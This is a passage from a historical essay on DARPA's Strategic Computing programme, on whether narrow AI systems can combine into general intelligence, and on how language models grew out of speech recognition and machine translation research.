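Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, deliberately set difficult milestones. He asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and recalled that he "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. They objected, and he settled for a schedule they still considered too hard. DARPA then added a demonstration six months before the first planned one, and later a yearly preview. Kelly invited the press. The vehicle was the programme's showpiece, and a public failure could have lost the programme support in Congress.

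Martin Marietta responded sensibly to these pressures by buying components that already worked and concentrating on whatever the next demonstration required, but this was bad for general research. One observer worried that the company was cutting corners, for instance by using the method that assumed flat ground. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the subcontractor could not test it in a car park. Because the milestones emphasised speed, the company neglected research that was best done slowly, such as how best to divide an image into regions.

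A milestone specifies what a machine must do in certain conditions, and the easiest way to meet it is often to build a machine that relies on those conditions. A program that can follow only the test road will pass the same demonstration as one that can follow any road, and will probably be ready sooner. The shortcut is similar when neural networks recognise tanks partly by the ground around them.

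The demonstrations also kept other researchers away from the vehicle. DARPA had intended universities to try out experimental software on it, but Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests of its own in just the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, who helped review the project in November 1987, praised the company's efforts but called the work "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones after the review and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The army, for which DARPA was nominally building the vehicle, had never shown much interest in it.

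But the demonstrations were only part of the problem. Carnegie Mellon's researchers did not find a general solution either, although their own research van, Navlab, ran slowly and out of the public eye, and they could change its software as they liked. In 1991 they repeated their view that no single vision system could deal with every kind of road, let alone every outdoor scene. They had also largely stopped using other universities' software, because they had found that programs worked better when they wrote them for the conditions the van would face.

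### The pilot's assistant and the fleet's planners

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems, which handled mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. The Good Science Project describes a demonstration of Lockheed's version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. But it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight.

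Faster computers could solve this problem, and the project's planners reasonably expected them to do so within a few years. The air force was pleased enough to start preparing the system for real aircraft, but the project ended in the early 1990s before the system was ready. If it had succeeded, it would have given pilots quick and perhaps very useful advice, but only about flying missions.

The navy's battle management project did best of the original three. Its developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters in Hawaii and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each new version and told the developers what to change. According to Roland and Shiman, the navy ended up with two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. They succeeded because the developers fitted them closely to the work of one headquarters,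 which also made them more specialised.

### A logistics planner, parallel computers and a chip service

DARPA added other applications as the programme went on. The most famous is DART, which helped plan logistics for the 1991 Gulf War. According to a 2002 article by Hedberg, quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, DARPA's director at the time, Victor Reis, said that within a few months DART had paid back everything the agency had invested in AI over 30 years. Roland and Shiman report the more modest claim that DART's contribution to the war justified Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

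Neither version comes with a calculation, and Reis was defending his own agency's spending. *ARPA and SCI* remarks that the claim could also reflect how inefficient military logistics had been, or how little DARPA had spent on AI. DART was probably worth having, but it was a narrow system. Its success shows that a military AI programme can pay off without getting any closer to general intelligence.

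The programme's work on parallel computers had a much wider influence. Conventional supercomputers were approaching physical limits on the speed of a single processor, and DARPA supported several alternatives. One was the Connection Machine, built by the start-up Thinking Machines, which divided a problem among thousands of simple processors. These computers were very hard to program for most purposes, and Thinking Machines eventually stopped making them. But they proved that large parallel machines could work, and *ARPA and SCI* traces many of today's parallel designs to projects DARPA funded in this period.

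DARPA also supported MOSIS, a service that made chips for researchers. It started in 1979 and later became part of the lowest layer of the Strategic Computing pyramid. A researcher submitted a chip design electronically, and MOSIS combined it with other people's designs in one production batch to share the cost. The researcher received a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. At its peak in 1989, MOSIS handled 1,880 projects. Its many uses included making experimental parallel computers and an early graphics chip.

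Parallel computing and MOSIS spread widely because they were not tied to any one application. Both are examples of inheritance, but later researchers inherited computing power and a cheap way to test chip designs, not intelligence. Speech recognition was the main success within AI, and it met or exceeded the programme's targets.

By the late 1980s DARPA could see that it would not reach machine intelligence. It moved its efforts into "high performance computing", with a new target of a trillion operations a second, and gradually abandoned the old goal without ever announcing that the programme had failed.

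### Why the programme fell short

*ARPA and SCI* argues that the technology wasn't ready and that DARPA's managers could have done little about it. The best evidence comes from comparing speech recognition with vision. Both had the same sponsor and went through the same management upheavals in the same years, but speech recognition met its targets while vision fell far short. The difference in results therefore probably came from the problems themselves.

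Some experts said near the start, before the programme failed, that the time was not ripe. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had worked on early air-defence computers, reviewed the plan for the Pentagon in 1984. Both doubted that AI was as advanced as DARPA believed. Brooks feared that gifted young scientists would "beat fruitlessly on unripe real problems or over-abstracted toy ones".

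Roland and Shiman emphasise management more, and conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". They count at least eight attempts to impose a management system, none of which lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left by the end of 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. DARPA had also signed contracts in the wrong order. Martin Marietta started on the vehicle in 1984, but some of the researchers due to improve its vision did not have contracts until 1986.

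All this did real damage, but better management could not have connected the vehicle to a generic expert system that did not exist. Roland and Shiman come close to accepting this. They contrast the programme with the Apollo moon landings, whose engineers had most of the components within reach, and write that no rational plan can connect things nobody has invented yet. They find it hard to see how Strategic Computing could have succeeded.

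Kahn's side of the dispute suggests another explanation, that applications were the wrong way to advance research. The land vehicle supports him, since Roland and Shiman conclude that it stifled new technology and used money that DARPA might have spent better on basic research. The Good Science Project thinks Kahn and Cooper were both partly right. Cooper's applications persuaded Congress to fund the programme, and the naval project shows that working closely with users can produce good software.

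Kahn's approach did not produce general AI either. The generic expert system, the part of the programme closest to his original idea, failed even though it had about three years of light supervision from DARPA and none of the vehicle's publicity. Pressure from the applications probably explains why the vehicle project produced so little reusable research, but it does not explain why nobody built a general machine intelligence. The lack of a workable method seems enough to explain that.

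Hayes-Roth reached much the same conclusion about expert systems, writing in 1993 that the current generation had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". He was not hostile to them, as he had spent years trying to build a generic one and still believed that they had a secure place in industry. But his conclusion concerned systems made of hand-written rules, and a military programme that relied on learning might have gone differently. Strategic Computing had largely discounted neural networks. Carnegie Mellon used them in Navlab's successor, which was built on an army truck with money from a later DARPA programme and drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway.

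## Whether many narrow systems combine into a general one

Strategic Computing rested partly on the idea that narrow systems could be combined into a general one. This idea never had a fair test because several of the component systems did not work. Many such components work now, which raises the question of what an army would get by buying and connecting a few hundred narrow programs.

The argument that many narrow systems could together amount to AGI starts from the definition of AGI, which concerns only the range of tasks a system can do. On this definition, a set of programs that covers the full human range qualifies, however little each can do alone. They would need only one more program, to route each request to the right specialist. Human minds may work somewhat like this. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of simple processes,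 none of them intelligent by itself. A single brain cell is narrower than any target recogniser, so narrow parts can evidently make up a general whole.

Joining programs can also produce abilities that none of them has alone. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, describe Shakey, a robot that DARPA funded between 1966 and 1972. Shakey could push a box off a raised platform by planning to clear an obstacle and roll up a ramp first. This took a planner, a camera, bump sensors and programs for moving around, working together. But Shakey operated in a few specially prepared rooms, and its plans typically had six steps.

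A more basic problem with the switchboard is that much of what people do doesn't belong to any one specialist. Brachman and his co-authors, who all managed AI programmes at DARPA, give the example of assembling a wooden desk. A person must read the instructions, recognise the parts, handle a screwdriver and check the result, and may notice that a drawer is going in upside down because they know what drawers are for. Neither a vision program, which lacks that knowledge, nor a furniture database, which cannot see the drawer, could notice the mistake alone. They conclude that adding up good results from each branch of AI "does not yield intelligence", because the critical ingredient is how the abilities use one another.

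### Where the "pile" sentence comes from

The best-known version of this reply is that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence". The sentence comes from *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Mike Loukides and Ben Lorica that the blog post *What is AI?* (2016) dates to June 29, 2016. People often credit it to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* lists it under her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, but she was quoting what she called a recent appraisal of the field. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, credits it correctly. Mitchell does hold a similar view, and Birhane reports that she counts the belief that narrow intelligence adds up to general intelligence among the main fallacies in AI.

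Loukides and Lorica discuss self-driving cars, which have to recognise obstacles, follow traffic rules and plan routes. These tasks draw on nearly every branch of AI, yet nobody would expect such a car to hold a conversation or lay out a garden. Engineers could add a bot that discusses the destination, recommends restaurants and plays chess with the passenger. Loukides and Lorica think this would only add to the list of abilities, because general intelligence depends on the integration between them.

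They assert this without proving it, and "never" is too strong if Minsky was even roughly right about people. One can defend the weaker claim that the arrangement of the parts matters a great deal and that buying more parts does not supply it.

Gaps matter too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes from research on human intelligence the idea that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. It scores machines with a family of averages, where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities and *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness:

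AGIₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Suppose a collection of programs scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth, perhaps long-term memory. With *p* = 1, which gives the ordinary average, it scores 90%. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the score falls to 63%. With *p* = −1, it is 9%. The same collection can therefore look nearly general or barely general, depending on how much one thinks a missing ability matters. None of these averages would show that a system with all ten abilities could not use them together.

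### Connections and errors

If engineers connect every module directly to every other, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces. Doubling the modules from ten to twenty therefore more than quadruples the interfaces, from 45 to 190. At each interface, the engineers must make sure that both modules interpret the data in the same way. An image recogniser may report a position in pixels when the supply planner needs map coordinates, or count a lorry and its trailer as two vehicles when the planner counts them as one. If engineers change one of the twenty modules, they could have to recheck 19 interfaces.

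These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since many modules have nothing to exchange. Engineers can also connect each module to a central hub that uses one common format, which reduces 190 connections to twenty. The format must then be able to express anything one module might need to pass to another. People can design such a format for a fixed set of jobs, but for an open-ended set it would have to be about as expressive as a human language.

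Errors accumulate as well. If a job takes twenty steps in a row and each succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For the whole job to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and uncorrected. If the system could detect every failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 95% of the time. Error correction can therefore solve the problem, but only if the system can detect the errors. If a speech program turns "fifteen lorries" into "fifty lorries", nothing in the phrase itself shows that it is wrong. To catch the mistake, the system needs information about how many lorries the unit owns, which may be in another module or missing altogether.

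Lockheed's engineers ran into a similar difficulty with the Pilot's Associate. They had carefully checked that its five expert systems could communicate. But Brachman and colleagues recount that when the team first ran all five together, each followed its own strategy, and the pilot received conflicting advice. The engineers then added a shared graph of plans and goals, so that every part of the system used the same account of what the pilot was trying to do. This was a good solution for a fighter aircraft, because specialists could write down its possible goals. Doing the same for everything a person might want to do would be much harder.

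### The assistant that became Siri

In 2003 DARPA launched the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme to build software that would do the work of an executive assistant. The research institute SRI International ran PAL's largest project, CALO, which involved more than 400 researchers, according to Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect. CALO could gather the documents for a meeting, transcribe the discussion, track what people had promised to do and draft slides for a presentation.

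DARPA wanted CALO to learn these things on the job by observing its user, instead of relying on a fixed set of actions. Different parts of CALO learned about the user's tasks, preferences, topics and contacts, and another program tried to keep their conclusions consistent. Every year DARPA tested how much the whole system had improved after a week of learning, and the project's survival depended on the result. This was a serious attempt at the sort of integration that Loukides and Lorica later called for. Brachman and colleagues, two of whom helped run or oversee the programme, admit that integration was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive.

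Some members of the project used the full system every day, but a much lighter one came into wide use. Cheyer's team had made a toolkit called Active Ontologies for connecting services, and SRI built a new company, Siri, around it. Apple bought Siri soon after the company released its app, and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in 2011. The assistant worked much like the switchboard described above. It identified which of several kinds of request the user was making, such as setting a reminder or finding a restaurant, and passed the details to a suitable service. Developers had to prepare each kind in advance. Brachman and colleagues acknowledge that CALO's abilities went well beyond Siri's.

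An earlier DARPA project had shrunk in the same way. Command Post of the Future, from the late 1990s, was supposed to combine planning, reasoning, a knowledge base, speech, gestures and visual displays in one system for commanders. Officers tested successive versions with the developers. The army eventually received a shared display on which staff could exchange information, without speech, gestures or the heavier knowledge-based components. The officers evidently, and sensibly, preferred a few functions that worked to many that almost worked, but testing with them led the developers to drop much of the integration DARPA had wanted.

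Cheyer believes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's long support. Siri clearly grew out of that support. It is harder to say whether Amazon and Google would have built their assistants anyway, and Cheyer made the claim in an article that DARPA supported. In any case, PAL's main legacy was the people and methods that others inherited, and the assistant itself never did much outside the office.

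### From desert races to driverless taxis

DARPA's other large integration effort of those years was a series of races for driverless vehicles. DARPA's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 1958–2018* (2018) traces them to a defence bill for 2001, in which Congress set the goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Attacks on convoys in Iraq soon made the goal more urgent. DARPA offered a cash prize to whoever won, whereas it had hired a contractor for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The table shows the results from DARPA (2014) and adds the length of the 2007 course.

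| Year | Course | Vehicles in the final | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None finished; the best covered 7.5 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | Five finished; Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| 2007 | About 60 miles in a staged city, with traffic | 11 | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won |

Stanley is an example of good integration. Its laser scanners measured the ground accurately, but only a short way ahead, while its camera had a longer range but could not reliably tell road from scrub. The software used the lasers to find a patch of safe ground just in front of the car, learned what that patch looked like to the camera, and searched the rest of the picture for similar ground. It kept learning as the car drove, so it could adapt when the surface changed. Combining the sensors let the software identify safe ground beyond the lasers'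 range, so the car could drive faster.

The task was still narrow. DARPA gave each team a file that listed points along the route, the width of the corridor and the speed limits, so Stanley never had to decide where to go or why. According to DARPA, the cars in 2007 also had to merge, overtake, park and take turns at junctions. This made the winners better at driving but did not require them to do anything else.

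Google co-founder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and a few years later persuaded Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanley's team, to start the project that became Waymo. Thrun recalls that most of his early staff had taken part in the races. The armed forces fell far short of the 2015 target, and the technology reached the public as a taxi service.

Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It continues to expand area by area, with additions in October in places as different as Nashville and Los Angeles (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

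Waymo's cars can drive in a much wider range of conditions than the Autonomous Land Vehicle could. They handle the traffic, weather and road layouts of many cities, whereas the Autonomous Land Vehicle struggled on a single road near Denver when the sun was low. Waymo's perception, prediction, planning and control systems work together well enough to carry passengers without a driver. But after two decades of work and millions of journeys, the combined system still only drives. Because the integration succeeded, this is stronger evidence than Strategic Computing's failure that combining narrow systems need not produce a general one.

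Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, comes close to the car that Loukides and Lorica imagined. The company began offering it to riders in August 2026, with Google's Gemini AI on board as an assistant for passengers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Gemini is a general-purpose model, and such a model can discuss restaurants, play some chess and suggest a layout for a garden, all things that Loukides and Lorica thought a driverless car could not do. The extra breadth came from adding a single component that was already broad, rather than from combining driving skills or adding a restaurant bot and then a chess bot.

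### Cognitive architectures

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem of connecting separate programs by designing the connections first. They build a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed design for a whole mind, with parts for perception, memory, decisions and action, to which people can add knowledge about any subject. One of the best known is Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s. DARPA and other military research agencies have given it funding.

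Soar repeats one cycle for every task:

1. A working memory holds a description of the current situation.
2. Rules in long-term memory propose possible actions and express preferences between them.
3. If the preferences single out one action, Soar carries it out and updates the situation.
4. If they do not, Soar treats the choice itself as a new problem and works on that, using the same cycle.
5. When it has solved the problem, it stores the answer as a new rule, so that it can act at once next time.

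A simulated pilot, for instance, may have rules that propose attacking either of two aircraft but no rule for choosing between them. Soar can simulate the consequences of each attack, pick the better one and store a rule for similar cases. Soar plans, decides and learns in a single process, so these functions cannot give conflicting advice as Lockheed's expert systems did.

The Soar architecture proved versatile. Its developers used it to reproduce part of XCON, the system that configured computers. In a large DARPA exercise in 1997, Soar pilots flew 722 simulated missions over about two days, planning and communicating much as human crews would. Rosie, a later program built on Soar, learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English, a real advance over programs built to play a single game.

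But people had to write more than 5,000 rules about air combat for the simulated pilots, and these rules would not help Soar configure computers. Storing answers as new rules makes Soar faster at reaching conclusions that its knowledge already supports. It does much less to supply knowledge that nobody has put in, although later versions added other kinds of learning. Soar resembles the generic expert system that DARPA wanted in the 1980s, and although it is more capable, it is general in the same limited sense.

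Researchers also did not agree on a single design. A 2018 survey by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, which Brachman and colleagues cite, catalogued 84 architectures from more than 900 projects. Such variety is normal in young research, but after forty years it suggests that engineers can know which abilities a mind needs and still know little about how to arrange them.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could match or exceed the abilities of a single general agent without anyone building such an agent. Many writers had assumed that very advanced AI would be a single agent with general abilities and goals of its own.

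Drexler argues that companies develop AI to do particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part, each with a limited purpose and budget. AI research also consists of tasks, including collecting data and designing, training and testing systems. As developers automate more of these, they can produce new services faster. Drexler's collection of services becomes comprehensive once it includes one that develops new services. If somebody asks for something that no existing service can do, the collection builds one that can. The whole system can then take on any task, although each service does a bounded job and stops.

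This answers the objection that nobody can list every task in advance, which defeats the idea of simply adding narrow systems together. It also allows some services to have broad knowledge. Drexler pointed out that good translation requires knowing a lot about the world, but that a translation system needs no goals beyond translating the text it is given.

However, the service that develops other services would have to be remarkably capable. It would have to do the work people now do to add an eleventh type of vehicle to a recogniser, then do the equivalent for tax law the next day. It would need to understand an unfamiliar request, divide it into parts and judge whether the answer was any good. Drexler could fairly reply that many services might share this work, with no single agent in charge. But the collection would then be general because its process of development is general, and an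 army with a thousand narrow programs has nothing comparable unless it has automated that process too.

Some jobs are hard to divide among narrow systems. If a commander's adviser uses one system to assess the terrain, another to assess the enemy's morale and a third to assess the politics, each answer may depend on the other two. The systems can exchange drafts until their answers are consistent, but the more they must share, the more they resemble a single system.

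Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's picture. Companies do sell AI largely as a service that carries out bounded tasks on request. But they mostly achieved breadth by training large models that could do many tasks from the start, rather than by building a separate service for each task.

### A general model with narrow tools

Such models now often call on specialised programs, and this has become the usual way of combining AI systems. Suppose an analyst gives a language model an aerial photograph and asks how long the unit in it could operate without new supplies. The model's developers have already given it a written description of each tool it may use and the information that tool needs. The model writes a request to a target recogniser, and ordinary software runs the recogniser and adds its answer, say 14 tanks and six fuel lorries, to the text the model is working from. The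 model then looks up fuel consumption in a database, sends the figures to a calculator, and writes a reply that explains its assumptions. The Pentagon's Maven system reportedly joins a language model to older recognition software in a broadly similar way.

The model acts as the hub, so twenty tools need twenty descriptions instead of 190 interfaces. The tools exchange information through it in human language and computer code, which can express nearly anything they need to share. This largely removes the first engineering obstacle. Errors still accumulate over long jobs, but a model with broad knowledge can catch some of them. It may flag a report of tanks in the middle of a lake, but it is less likely to flag one that misidentifies a new missile launcher as a T-72, because that report is plausible.

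One can find out where the generality lies by imagining the system without some of its parts. Without the recogniser, the model would be worse at identifying vehicles, but it could still translate a captured letter, discuss the politics of the region or help to write a program. Without the model, the recogniser, database and calculator could each do one job, and nothing would connect the analyst's question to any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings point in the same direction, since their language model with tools beat the plain chatbot on autonomy but not on generality. (The two systems used different models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

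Tools widen what a model can do by supplying exact arithmetic, recent information and the means to act on other computers. A model that can write and run its own programs can also make simple tools that it lacks, a modest version of Drexler's service for developing services. A narrow military system could be a valuable tool, particularly if it has data or sensors that no one else has. But if a ministry connected all its existing programs to a language model, most of the resulting breadth would come from the model, and the ministry would keep most of it if it disconnected the programs again.

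## How methods built for speech recognition and translation became general

Today's combined systems get most of their breadth from a language model. The model's basic task, predicting the next word, comes from research on speech recognition, and its design comes from research on machine translation. Armed forces and intelligence agencies helped pay for both kinds of research for decades because they wanted to read Russian and to give computers spoken requests. None of them asked for a general-purpose model. Language models are therefore the best example of a general system whose methods came from narrow ones.

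### Translating Russian with six rules

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The operator, who knew no Russian, typed a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The system had only 250 dictionary entries and six rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

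The rules worked by matching codes. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". A code in its dictionary entry made the program check the word's ending. The ending *-a* had the code 222, so the program chose "angle". A different ending would have led it to choose "coal". Another rule then translated *-a* as "of" and moved it in front, producing "of angle".

Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, predicted that machines might be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three" years. Newspapers also reported a prediction that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. From 1956 the CIA funded a full-scale project at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation, the US agency for civilian research. Within a few months the researchers abandoned the 1954 coding scheme. It had worked because they had chosen the sentences in advance, with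 no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

In 1964 the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review machine translation. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), cited a test in which people given unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers read 21% more slowly than people given human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. ALPAC also found that the government had more translators than it needed, and saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon.

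According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC review ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years, although a few projects carried on. ALPAC put past spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks only $12 million or $13 million of this went to machine translation research in the United States. He also thinks it was unfair of ALPAC to compare the new systems with the 1954 demonstration, which could translate little besides its sample sentences.

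ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations, and it still recommended research on language for its own sake. It quoted Victor Yngve, who ran a translation project at MIT and believed the field had met a "semantic barrier". He thought a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text. If good translation requires knowledge of the text's subject, translation is a broader task than it looks. Nobody in 1966 knew how to give a machine that knowledge.

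### DARPA's speech understanding programme

Pierce had an equally low opinion of speech recognition. In 1969 he wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," and compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, started a programme to build machines that could understand continuous speech. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that he acted against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee and committed $3 million a year for five years. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his own advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, a limited subject and a quiet room.

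The best-known result was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon University. The table uses figures from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing needed for each second of speech | About 300 million instructions | Roughly a tenth of that |

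Harpy's developers first compiled all the sentences it could accept, with their possible pronunciations, into one large network. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the sound. It saved time by keeping only the paths that were nearly as good as the best one so far, a method called beam search.

Harpy could recognise only requests for documents, and only if they were phrased in ways its developers had allowed for. It also relied on sound templates made for each speaker. In a separate test with spoken digits, using general templates instead of speaker-specific ones raised the error rate from 2% to 7%.

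DARPA and the research teams had never fully agreed on how to test the systems, so they argued about whether Harpy had met the targets. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. According to the National Research Council, DARPA ended it without funding the planned second five years.

The programme's most influential system was probably Dragon, which James Baker had built earlier as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats the sound as evidence of a hidden sequence of words and assigns a probability to each step in the sequence. It made fewer errors than Carnegie Mellon's first system but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy's developers copied Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities for moving from one step to the next. Speech researchers later returned to those probabilities, and IBM was already working with them.

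### Choosing between words that sound alike

IBM had its own reason for studying speech. Frederick Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company feared computers would soon be so fast that customers would stop needing better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a great deal of computing power, and IBM set up a research group in 1972. Jelinek, who soon took charge of it, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He and his colleagues treated speech as such a message. The speaker has words in mind, the listener receives only a noisy sound, and the recogniser must work out the most likely words.

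Let *A* be the sound and *W* a possible sequence of words. The recogniser should choose the *W* with the highest probability given the sound, written *P*(*W*|*A*). This is hard to estimate directly, but by Bayes' theorem it equals *P*(*A*|*W*)·*P*(*W*)/*P*(*A*). Since *P*(*A*) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser can ignore it and choose the *W* that maximises

*P*(*A*|*W*) · *P*(*W*)

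The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all.

Suppose a sailor says "the ship sails at nine". Divided into words slightly differently, the same sounds make "the ship's ales at nine". The table uses invented numbers, in which the wrong phrase fits the sound a little better.

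| Words | Fit with the sound | Probability of the words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ship's ales at nine | 0.0020 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| the ship sails at nine | 0.0016 | 1 in 10 million | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The correct phrase scores 800 times higher, entirely because people are much more likely to say it. IBM's researchers called the first factor the acoustic model and the second, *P*(*W*), the language model.

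### How to estimate the probability of a sentence

Nobody can count how often people say every possible sentence, since most sentences are new. But one can build up the probability of a sentence a word at a time, as Jelinek sets out:

*P*(*W*) = *P*(*w*₁) · *P*(*w*₂|*w*₁) · *P*(*w*₃|*w*₁, *w*₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. A language model therefore predicts the next word, whether it is used to recognise speech or to run a chatbot.

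IBM's group simplified this by using only the two previous words, which makes a trigram model. If "the ship" occurs 2,000 times in a collection of text and "sails" follows it 40 times, the model gives "sails" a probability of 2% after "the ship". The trouble is that many perfectly good combinations never occur in the collection, and a probability of zero would prevent the recogniser from ever choosing them. The group therefore mixed three frequencies, *f*, with weights that add up to 1:

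*P*(*w*₃|*w*₁, *w*₂) = λ₃ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₁, *w*₂) + λ₂ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₂) + λ₁ *f*(*w*₃)

Suppose that "the ship founders" never occurs in the training text, that "founders" follows "ship" one time in 1,000, and that "founders" makes up one word in 50,000 overall. If these three frequencies are weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "founders" after "the ship" is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000002, or about 0.03%. The phrase is therefore unlikely but possible, which seems right.

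IBM's researchers had expected to need something more sophisticated than trigrams. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group used trigrams in Tangora, a dictation system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words that ran at roughly the speed of speech by 1984. Users had to pause between words, and the system had to be trained on each user's voice.

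The group also devised perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is on average as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely words. Developers of language models still use perplexity or its logarithm.

### From speech to translation

The acoustic model is useful only for speech. The language model contains no information about sound, so researchers could use it for any task that involves choosing plausible words. In 1987 IBM's group applied it to translation from French. To translate a French sentence *F*, their program looked for the English sentence *E* that maximised

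*P*(*F*|*E*) · *P*(*E*)

As Jelinek remarks, the formula for translation differed from the one for speech recognition only in its letters. The first factor measures how well the English matches the French, and the second is a language model that gives good English a higher probability. The researchers estimated the first factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. They needed no rules like Georgetown's, and none of them could speak French when they began. A reviewer rejected their first paper in 1988, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science".

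Other researchers soon described the language model as a component with many uses. *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, lists speech recognition, translation and any other application that must process language with incomplete knowledge. This is a clear case of inheritance, since the method moved from one narrow task to another while each system stayed narrow. Neither Tangora, which took dictation, nor the translation program could do the other's task.

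### Shared tests and shared data

DARPA began paying for speech recognition on a large scale again in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. The argument over Harpy had taught it to settle the test in advance. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, with restarting funding by emphasising evaluation, and they believe that no other sort of programme could have won money at the time, at least in America. The tests typically worked like this:

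1. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, defined a task and a way to score it.
2. Every team received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to train its system.
3. Each team ran its finished system on new recordings.
4. The teams compared their scores and explained their methods to each other.

The usual score for speech recognition was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the system prints "show ships near the Hawaii", one word is missing and one is extra, so the error rate is two out of five, or 40%.

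One early speech recognition task used a vocabulary of 997 words and questions about naval ships, such as how many were in Galveston on May 3. In 1988 results reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling*, the system got 29.4% of words wrong without a language model. Using a list of permitted word pairs as the language model reduced this to 6.3%, and giving each pair a probability reduced it to 4.2%. The improvement would have been smaller for ordinary conversation, because the test sentences came from a fixed set of patterns that made the next word unusually easy to predict.

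Groups outside the programme, including AT&T, the University of Cambridge and the French laboratory LIMSI, joined the tests. The National Research Council concludes that everyone quickly adopted whatever worked best, and that the best techniques soon reached commercial products. It adds that this quick adoption may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. John Prange of the National Security Agency had the same worry in 1992, when many of the speech groups were using variations on hidden Markov models.

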